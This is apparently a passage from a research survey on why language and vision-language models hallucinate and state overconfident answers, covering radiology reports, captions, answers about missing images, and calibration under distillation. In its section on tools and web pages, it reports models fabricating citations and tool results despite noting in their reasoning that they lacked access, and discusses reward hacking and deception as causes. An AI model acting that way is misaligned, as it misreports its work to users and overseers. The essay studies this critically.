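Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, started with a model that already hallucinated prior exams. They point out that this wastes radiologists' time and can also leave a finding unclear, since a reader who learns only that "cardiac size is unchanged" still doesn't know whether the heart is enlarged.

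They had GPT-4 edit 19,806 reports line by line. "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present", and lines with no information about the current image disappeared. Each original report and its edited version then formed a pair for direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β [log π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]).

Here x is the image with background notes, y₁ the edited report, y₂ the original, π the model in training and π₀ its starting version. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls as the edited report becomes more likely relative to the original. Because most lines are the same in both reports, Banerjee and colleagues also tried giving the unchanged lines half weight or none.

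| Model | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | Reports with at least one such line | Reports with a serious error (expert review of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Preference-trained, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Preference-trained, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| Preference-trained, changed lines only | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

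The first two columns come from a search for 43 word fragments, including "new" and "still". This search overcounts somewhat. On the reports that experts also checked, it found 0.76 references per report, while the experts found 0.63. Both counts ranked the methods similarly.

GPT-4 missed many comparisons when it edited Banerjee and colleagues' training reports, which still contained 23,169 lines that mentioned an earlier exam, or 1.17 per report. The model fine-tuned on them wrote 1.28 per report, so it seems to have imitated its training text quite faithfully. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that cleaner training text is not enough and that the preference loss is necessary, but their edited text was still full of comparisons. RadTex's training text had far fewer of the phrases its filter could detect, and retraining alone was enough.

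Preference training is probably less affected by bad editing because it responds to differences between the two reports in a pair. A comparison that GPT-4 missed appears in both reports and has little effect, while one that it removed appears only in the rejected report. Responding to differences did harm in Lin and colleagues' biography pilot, where the model exaggerated the style of the preferred texts.

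The word "non-existent" may not fit every case. Where the radiologist had noted which earlier exams were available for comparison, Banerjee and colleagues included that note in the prompt, so the model could tell that an earlier exam existed but not what it showed. In those cases, "compared with the prior study" may be a true statement about the patient's history, but "the opacity has increased" is still a guess.

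The other obvious remedy is to give the model the earlier scan. The model can then base its comparisons on that scan, and the developer doesn't have to edit the radiologist's sentences. The training set would need to include patients without an earlier scan, so that the model also learns how to write a report without a comparison.

### Captions with more detail than the model can see

In radiology the missing information is a separate image. A caption writer has the same image as the model but can make out more detail in it. One photograph in DOCCI, a set of images with long human-written captions, shows a monorail in Las Vegas. Its caption mentions three limousines parked below the track and a hotel sign that reads "SAHARA". A small model may be unable to count the cars or read the sign, but ordinary training still rewards it for producing both details.

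Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, adapted the captions to the model. Their method, KnowAda, works as follows.

1. A language model turns each caption into questions, such as how many limousines there are.
2. The model that is about to be trained answers each question several times from the image.
3. If more than 20% of its answers are wrong, the detail counts as unknown.
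4. Google's Gemini rewrites the caption without the unknown details, so that "three limousines" becomes "vehicles".

They then trained three small models on the original or the adapted captions and had people check the statements in the models' captions for new images.

| Model | False statements, original captions | False statements, adapted captions | True details covered, original | True details covered, adapted |
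|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 20.4% | 18.3% | 43.2% | 38.9% |
| TinyLLaVA | 51.8% | 34.5% | 31.4% | 22.5% |
| LLaVA-7B | 33.4% | 17.1% | 48.1% | 31.8% |

The models invented less but also described less of each picture. LLaVA-7B's captions shrank from an average of 109 words to 55. The human ratings cover only 20 images per model, or about 175 statements, so the two-point change for PaliGemma means little.

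Yanuka and colleagues believe the model made false statements because its training captions included details it couldn't see. They ran a good control, using the same procedure but removing details at random. By their automatic measure, 47.2% of LLaVA-7B's statements were false after training on the original captions, 34.7% after random removal, and 33.7% after removal of the details the model couldn't see. Random removal therefore produced more than nine-tenths of the improvement. The experiment supports the claim that more detailed training captions cause more false statements, since a model trained on sparser captions attempts less and gets less wrong. It gives only slight support to the more specific claim that the cause is details the model can't see.

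Random removal may have worked so well partly because it also deleted many details the model couldn't see. But if those details were the main cause, targeting them should have helped by much more than one point. Adapting captions still has some advantage over cruder ways of shortening them. When Yanuka and colleagues cut whole sentences, or asked Gemini to drop difficult details without testing the model, the results were worse at every level of coverage.

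### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Some models describe images they were never given. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to models without an image. They counted a response as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also contained instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models did it 90–100% of the time.

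Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing any image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. Such a model may diagnose skin cancer when a patient's photograph fails to upload.

Companies have since replaced these models, but the problem is widespread among models tested in 2026. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples and found rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. It proposes a separate program that checks whether the image matches the question and withholds the answer if it doesn't. This brought the rate down to about 6–7%, which protects the user but doesn't change what the model has learned.

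Accuracy scores can hide the behaviour, because models can answer many questions from the text alone. On MicroVQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Asadi and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles training on hint-conditioned output. They trained a text-only language model with three billion parameters on more than half a million questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the image-reading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

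This model often answered new questions correctly because it had learned patterns in how the questions were written and in which findings are common. But it can't take in images, so any account it gives of what an X-ray shows is invented to justify its answer. Good performance without the hint, which *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* calls question-only transfer, therefore doesn't rule out feigning. A student can learn to predict the answer and still give a false account of how it got there. Measuring how much of this the training added would also require counting invented findings before training.

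### Why models answer without an image

Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that large commercial models may learn to ignore images during training. A model is given an image, a question and the correct answer, and because it is already very good at predicting text, it may learn to answer from the question alone. They add that GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They take this as a sign of two modes, one cautious and one in which the model behaves as if it could see the image. A simpler possibility is that the model puts less work into an answer when asked to guess.

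Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, turn the hypothesis into mathematics. For an image V, a question Q and an answer A, compare the best model that uses the image with the best model that ignores it. The difference in their training loss is

I(A; V | Q),

the same kind of conditional mutual information as in Yang and colleagues' formula, with the image in place of the hint. Here it measures how much a model loses by not looking. If the questions nearly give away their answers, this quantity is close to zero, and training hardly distinguishes a model that looks from one that doesn't.

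Their second point concerns the missing image itself. Ordinary training sets pair every question with the right picture, so nothing in the loss determines what the model does with a blank one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p(v | q) dv.

This is the average teacher from the theory of imitation, except that the model arrives at it by extrapolation. It would also explain the excess of disease, because people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something abnormal. But the formula is an assumption about how models generalise, and other behaviour would fit the training data equally well. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports evidence from models' internal activity for two mechanisms behind these answers. Ahmed and colleagues describe them as spurious internal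 images and textual biases, and consider both compatible with their own account.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested the effect of training data by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on different mixtures of examples. They gave it questions with a blank image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another patient's X-ray) or a wrong image from a different field. The table shows how often it answered as if the image supported the question.

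| Added training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Refused with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right images, plus blank ones with refusals | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, plus refusals of unanswerable questions about them | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
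| Right images, plus blank and wrong ones with refusals | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on correct pairs alone raised the overall rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 96.4%. It also raised accuracy on real images from 49.0% to 56.2%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

During this training, the model had the right image for every question and could in principle see the basis for every answer. The image was missing only in the test. Unsupported answers can therefore come from training data with nothing missing, as well as from data whose writer knew more than the model.

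Part of the rise may only reflect a change in style. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original model to answer directly, with no extra training, its rate of unsupported answers went from 44.7% to 89.9%. Under their scoring, a response to a wrong image passes only if it points out the problem or describes what the image really shows, and a one-word answer does neither. If fine-tuning mainly taught the model to give short answers, that alone could explain much of the rise. The language model that did the scoring was also too strict, since humans judged only about 60% of the responses it flagged to be mirages.

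The rows with refusals are harder to explain by style. Training on blank images fixed the model's responses to blank images but didn't improve its responses to wrong ones. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image helped only a little. Kang and colleagues found the same with trivia, where training on "I don't know" worked as intended only when that answer was attached to questions the model couldn't answer. A model seems to learn to refuse in the situations where its training examples contain refusals.

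A similar recipe reduced rates of 45–88% to 3–18% on ten open models. As a side effect, one model refused some valid images, and the share it refused ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs that differed only in random seed. The recipe's success also doesn't prove that missing examples caused the original behaviour, since training can remove a behaviour whatever its cause. The companies behind GPT-5, Gemini and Claude don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how many blank or mismatched images it contained.

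### Tools not used and pages not opened

People who write "I ran this and got 42" generally had a computer to run it on, and people who cite a web page could generally open it. A model trained on their text may not have these tools when someone uses it. Imitation therefore seems a plausible explanation for invented tool results and citations. But deployed models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which can produce the same behaviour by rewarding answers that look complete.

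Anthropic measures this with two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the task needs a tool that the model doesn't have, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database. In the other, an attachment is missing or a placeholder is unfilled. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview avoided fabrication on 84.8% of the tool tasks. In June, Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 relative to Sonnet 4.6. This improvement suggests that developers can influence the behaviour, but it doesn't show which part of the training made the difference.

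Some models have fabricated results even after noting the problem in their private reasoning. In 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* described a test in which OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that it couldn't access web addresses, but went ahead without telling the user. The article suggests that the model's overconfident answers may result from reward hacking, or earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. On this account, the model learned that satisfying answers score well even when it has to make them up.

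Halstead and Westover document a related problem in o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model. They asked it for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. Models sometimes claim to have completed such tasks when they are unable to do them, and Halstead and Westover report that o3-mini's reasoning often showed intentional deception. They argue that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its written policies before answering, could cause this, but they also list alternative hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them.

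Deliberative alignment uses hint-conditioned output. A model writes its reasoning with the relevant policy in its prompt, and a student is then trained on that reasoning with the policy removed from the prompt. But the same policies recur across many examples, so the student can memorise them as it could a fixed system prompt. A missing policy would also be a better explanation for false references to policies than for false claims to have carried out an algorithm.

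The private reasoning is evidence against the simplest imitation account. A model that merely imitated someone with a web browser would be unlikely to write first that it can't open web pages. In the brownie case, the model stated the relevant fact in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer, which better fits a reward for complete-looking answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what led to its answer. Imitation could also have produced the habit of citing sources, and reinforcement learning could then have strengthened it.

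A company could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the same impossible requests to saved copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning. If the earlier copy already produces false claims of having run code or opened web pages, imitation is enough to produce the behaviour. If the claims appear or become more common only after reinforcement learning, the rewards are the more likely cause.

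## Calibration research: does the student inherit the teacher's certainty?

A student model may be overconfident because it imitates the tone of a better-informed teacher, or because reinforcement learning rewards a lucky guess as much as a known answer. Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking a model to end each answer with a number, such as "Confidence: 0.85", and comparing these numbers with how often the answers are right.

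### Four measures and ten answers

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups and finds how far each group's average confidence is from its accuracy. It is the average of these distances, Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where n_b of the N answers fall in group b.
- The *Brier score* is the average of (q − o)², where q is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
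- The *overconfidence gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy.
- *Strict pairwise ranking* is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. The more common AUROC measure also gives half credit for ties.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, three of them correct, and 60% in the other five, one of them correct. Its mean confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 40%, so the gap is 35 points. The ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.6| = 0.35. The Brier score is (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.325. The four correct and six wrong answers form 24 pairs, and the correct answer has the higher stated confidence in 12 of them, so the ranking score is 0.5.

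| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Gap | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 4 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 35 points | 0.50 |
| Always 100% | 7 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30 points | 0 |
| Always 70% | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 points | 0 |

If the second row is the first model after training, three of the four measures have improved, but only because the model gets more answers right. Its confidence no longer helps a user decide which answers to check. The third model's confidence doesn't help with this either, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The gap can also mislead, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others, whereas ECE counts both.

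### Three propositions about an informed teacher

Zhang, Peng and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that on-policy self-distillation makes models overconfident because the teacher has a hint. They studied two methods: SDFT, where the teacher's prompt contains a model answer to the question, and SDPO, where it contains one of the student's own successful attempts. The student ends each answer with a confidence score, so training also moves its predictions for the digits of that score toward the teacher's.

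Three propositions support the argument. In them, μ(X) is the chance of a correct answer given only the question X, and μ_T(X, Z) is the chance given both the question and the hint Z.

1. *Information gap.* If the hint helps to predict whether the answer is right, no rule based on the question alone can reproduce μ_T(X, Z). The best guess under squared error is μ(X), which leaves an average error of E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)] > 0.
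2. *Entropy collapse.* If the hint helps to predict the text A, the teacher is less uncertain about that text on average, because H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X). Zhang and colleagues argue that training forces the student to become equally certain.
3. *Optimism bias.* Developers choose hints that help. If these hints never lower the expected chance of success on a question and raise it on some, the average target is too high, or E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0.

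The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't prove that the student will be overconfident. In the first proposition, the student's best guess is μ(X), which is the calibrated answer. Zhang and colleagues reply that the actual loss pushes the student toward μ_T on each example, but these pushes can average out over many examples. The second proposition's inequality concerns the teacher, and its effect on the student depends on the loss. Both methods use reverse KL, which did make the best student more certain in the four-city example, but a model can assign its next word a high probability and still write "Confidence: 0.3". The third proposition follows almost directly from its premise.

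An informed teacher could even improve calibration. It has a solution as well as the student's attempt, so it could favour a confidence near 1 after a right answer and near 0 after a wrong one. A student that matched the average of these outputs would be calibrated. Reverse KL would push the student's confidence too high on answers that are usually right and too low on answers that are usually wrong. If the teacher gave its preferred confidence a probability of 99%, the student that minimized reverse KL would write "1.0" about 71% of the time on answers that are right 60% of the time, and about 29% of the time on answers that are right 40% of the time. The student would become overconfident in general only if the teacher favoured high confidence even after wrong answers.

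The student might inherit the teacher's certainty because the teacher's prompt includes a stated confidence. In SDFT, the model answer in that prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher can copy. In SDPO, the successful attempt includes the student's own stated confidence, which is usually high. The experiments therefore test the combined effect of a solution and a written claim of certainty. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the more general point that a hint changes how a teacher behaves as well as what information it has.

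### Higher confidence, smaller gaps

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with long reasoning turned off. The two tasks were answering four-option chemistry questions and choosing the right software function and arguments for a request. The table shows each score before and after SDFT.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
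| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0% → 49.1% | 0.897 → 0.972 | 58.7 → 48.1 | 0.307 → 0.387 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7% → 67.6% | 0.971 → 0.996 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 0.396 → 0.085 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8% → 45.2% | 0.831 → 0.882 | 49.3 → 43.0 | 0.488 → 0.397 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4% → 67.6% | 0.911 → 0.981 | 36.7 → 30.5 | 0.351 → 0.503 |

The paper states that distillation widens the overconfidence gap, but in its own results the gap narrows in all four SDFT cases and all four SDPO runs. Confidence rises every time, but accuracy rises more. ECE and the Brier score also improve in all four SDFT cases. However, a model whose stated confidence is already 97% has almost no room to become more confident, so its gap mostly reflects how often it is wrong.

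The clearest damage is to Qwen3-8B's ranking score on tool use, which fell from 0.396 to 0.085. After training, the model gave nearly every answer the same confidence. But Olmo's score on the same task rose, and on science Qwen3-8B improved while Olmo got worse. The tool-use test was also probably small, since the accuracies in the table all match whole numbers out of 68. That would leave only 22 wrong answers to rank after SDFT.

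A comparison with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method with no hinted teacher, also weakens the case that the hint harms calibration. GRPO had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than SDPO in three of four comparisons. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO's ECE was 0.169 on science and 0.304 on tool use, against 0.157 and 0.298 for SDPO. On Olmo, it was 0.353 on science and 0.286 on tool use, against 0.286 and 0.314 for SDPO. The two methods' ranking scores never differed by more than 0.05.

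The missing control is the same distillation with a teacher that has no hint, which is needed because distillation can harm calibration by itself. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that the standard method transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration, and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) says the process adds systematic distortions of its own.

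Zhang and colleagues also tested twelve commercial and open models on the chemistry questions and describe a "scaling law of miscalibration", in which greater capability doesn't eliminate overconfidence. DeepSeek-V3.1's mean stated confidence was 1.000, but its accuracy was 56.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence matched its accuracy (0.838 and 83.8%), and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident (0.608 and 63.3%). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate (71.9% and 72.9%), but their mean stated confidence was 0.997 and 0.802. Something other than capability accounts for that difference, but the companies don't publish their training methods in full, so the table isn't enough to determine whether hinted teachers are involved.

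### Replacing the teacher's number

The remedy in *The Illusion of Certainty*, called CaOPD, keeps the hint and changes the confidence target.

1. The student attempts a question eight times without the hint, and a program checks the answers.
2. The share it gets right, say 0.375, becomes the target.
3. The method writes this number over the confidence in the student's attempt, and also over the confidence score in the teacher's prompt.
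4. Training proceeds as before.

One attempt per question would not be enough, because the target could only be 0 or 1. Eight attempts allow nine levels.

Applied on top of SDFT, CaOPD lowered Qwen3-8B's mean confidence on science to 0.382 and raised its ranking score to 0.599, with accuracy of 50.0%. On tool use, the ranking score recovered from 0.085 to 0.555. Applied on top of SDPO, CaOPD reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on tool use from 0.298 to 0.133. In one example, both the SDFT and CaOPD models added unrequested arguments to a request for a Bible verse, but the SDFT model stated a confidence of 1.00 and the CaOPD model 0.10.

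These results are also the paper's best evidence about what causes the student's overconfidence. The solution stayed in the teacher's prompt and only the confidence numbers changed, so showing the teacher a solution doesn't necessarily make the student overconfident. The results still support the claim that students copy whatever confidence their training data states. They give little reason to think that the teacher's extra knowledge would raise the student's stated confidence if the training data hadn't included the 1.0 ratings.

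CaOPD leaves larger calibration errors than one would expect from the headline figures. Zhang and colleagues call its gap of −0.7 points on tool use exceptionally well aligned, but the ECE is 0.228, so large errors in both directions are cancelling out. They also describe calibration as a skill that carries over to new tasks. After training on tool use, the CaOPD model had a lower ECE on chemistry than the SDFT model (0.358 against 0.599), but it ranked its answers no better (0.348 against 0.353). After training on chemistry, the CaOPD model's mean confidence on tool use was 0.954, but its accuracy was 64.7%.

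When no program can check the answers, the hint can be used to estimate how often the student is right. In a variant of CaOPD, the teacher writes a reference answer while seeing the hint, and the student's confidence target is the share of its own attempts that agree with that answer. The student therefore doesn't have to imitate the confidence of a model that has seen the hint. On science, this variant had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.271, almost the same as when a program checked the answers (0.266).

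### Signals that models already hold

A student can state honest confidence only if something in its computation indicates how likely its answer is to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports evidence of such a signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) updates this finding for models that reason at length before answering.

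They used 10,000 trivia questions to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates the chance that a model's answer is right from its internal activity just before it answers. On new trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, compared with 0.015 for the probe's estimate. On questions about less famous people and places, the figures were 0.529 and 0.014, although the probe had not been trained on that set. The model's internal activity therefore contained a much better estimate of its accuracy than its stated confidence.

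The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. It is poor at picking the right answer from several attempts at the same question, performing about as well as choosing the most common answer. It also misses firm misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave that option an average score of 0.67.

Xi and colleagues then trained students on the model's own reasoning, with different confidence numbers written in. No teacher had a hint.

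| Confidence in the training text | ECE on trivia | Average ECE on three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-14B) | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| The model's original numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| The model's success rate on the question | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| The probe's estimate | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Each student ended up closest to the kind of number it had trained on. So a student does inherit the certainty in its training text, even when the writer and student have the same knowledge.

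The third row is relevant to CaOPD, which also uses success rates. The success rate measured how well the model did on each training question more accurately than the probe, but training on it produced a worse student. Xi and colleagues suggest that some of the variation in success rates isn't reflected in the model's internal activity, so the student can only memorise it question by question. In this way a success rate resembles a hint the student can't infer. They support this with two mixed targets. Combining the probe's ordering of the examples with the success rates' values gave an average ECE of 0.145 on the other tests, while combining the success rates' ordering with the probe's values gave 0.233. CaOPD may have less of this problem because it trains on the student's own fresh attempts and updates the rates as it goes.

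### Pretraining and grading as rival causes

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains confident falsehoods in terms of pretraining and grading, without involving a hinted teacher. An earlier version appeared as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

The first part compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training source and half plausible false ones, and call a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If e is the share this rule gets wrong, then

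hallucination rate ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, is a calibration error that concerns how much probability the model gives to whole texts, not the confidence it states. Ordinary pretraining drives δ toward zero. If the rule misjudges 10% of statements and the other terms are small, the model hallucinates at least 20% of the time. A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape the bound, but only because its δ would be large.

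For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, e is large because no pattern connects a name to a date. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved a narrower result that did not cover prompts or abstention. The newer theorem covers both and shows that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training data was true.

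This part overlaps with the behaviour-cloning argument more than it competes with it. If a person's birthday appears in only one obituary, whoever wrote that obituary knew the date, so a model trained on it is learning to imitate a writer who knew something the model may not.

Grading is the main alternative explanation for why models feign knowledge. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour models that guess. On a set of obscure factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini.

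Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject the change. Under scoring that deducted a point for each wrong answer, however, the change raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The researchers also stated the scoring rule in the question, with a penalty equivalent to three or nine points per mistake. All four models still answered so often that they scored below the zero they would have received by never answering.

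This shows that the incentive exists and that the models are overconfident, but not that the incentive caused the overconfidence. In a talk about the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala cites an OpenAI technical report in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and later training made it less so. That fits the grading account, but later training usually includes imitation of informed writers as well as reinforcement learning.

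### Rewarding accurate confidence

A better test trains the same model under two grading rules. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence. One copy earned a reward only for being right. The other also stated a confidence q and earned

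reward = o − (q − o)²,

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call this method RLCR. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.20. With honest confidence the average reward is p², where p is the chance of being right, so the model also gains by choosing its best answer. A logarithmic penalty would not have this property. It has no upper limit, so a model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with a confidence of zero.

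| Model | Accuracy on the training task | ECE on the training task | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for accurate confidence too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ECE of 0.37 in the second row equals the model's error rate, which is what a model that always claimed full certainty would score. Its AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, is consistent with such behaviour. On the six other tests, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 although accuracy hardly changed. Reinforcement learning with simple grading can therefore make a model more overconfident without an informed teacher. However, this copy had to state its confidence only in the test, so training never directly rewarded or penalised the number.

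In this experiment, training for honest confidence lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on the training task and did not lower it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss. In their four comparisons, models trained with RLCR were 4 to 9 points less accurate than models trained with GRPO. On science, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% with RLCR and 74.5% with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties make models too cautious. In theory, a model that has found the best policy loses no accuracy, but training may stop short of that policy. The gap may also reflect poorer tuning, since researchers often tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Damani and colleagues also saw a loss when they first fine-tuned a model on another model's written analyses of uncertainty. That model became the best calibrated in mathematics but lost a good deal of accuracy on other subjects.

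A simpler change is to reward the model for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The unstable KnowRL runs are still a reason for caution.

### How to tell the explanations apart

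Hints, copied numbers and grading can all raise a model's stated confidence, and an experiment could vary them one at a time. To isolate the effect of the teacher's knowledge, researchers could repeat Kaur and colleagues' comparison of a larger teacher with and without the solution, adding a question about confidence at the end and keeping confidence scores out of every prompt. If the two students were equally overconfident, the hint would not be the cause.

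Another version would give the teacher an unrelated solution that ends in "Confidence: 1.0". If the student's confidence rose as much as it does under SDFT, the written number would be enough to explain the effect.

Researchers could also test the hint's effect question by question. If overconfidence comes from the teacher's advantage, the student should become most overconfident on the questions where the hint raised the teacher's success rate the most. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the overconfidence came from simple grading, which rewards a guess equally regardless of what a teacher might have known. The test needs only the success rates with and without the hint, and CaOPD already collects the rate without the hint during training.
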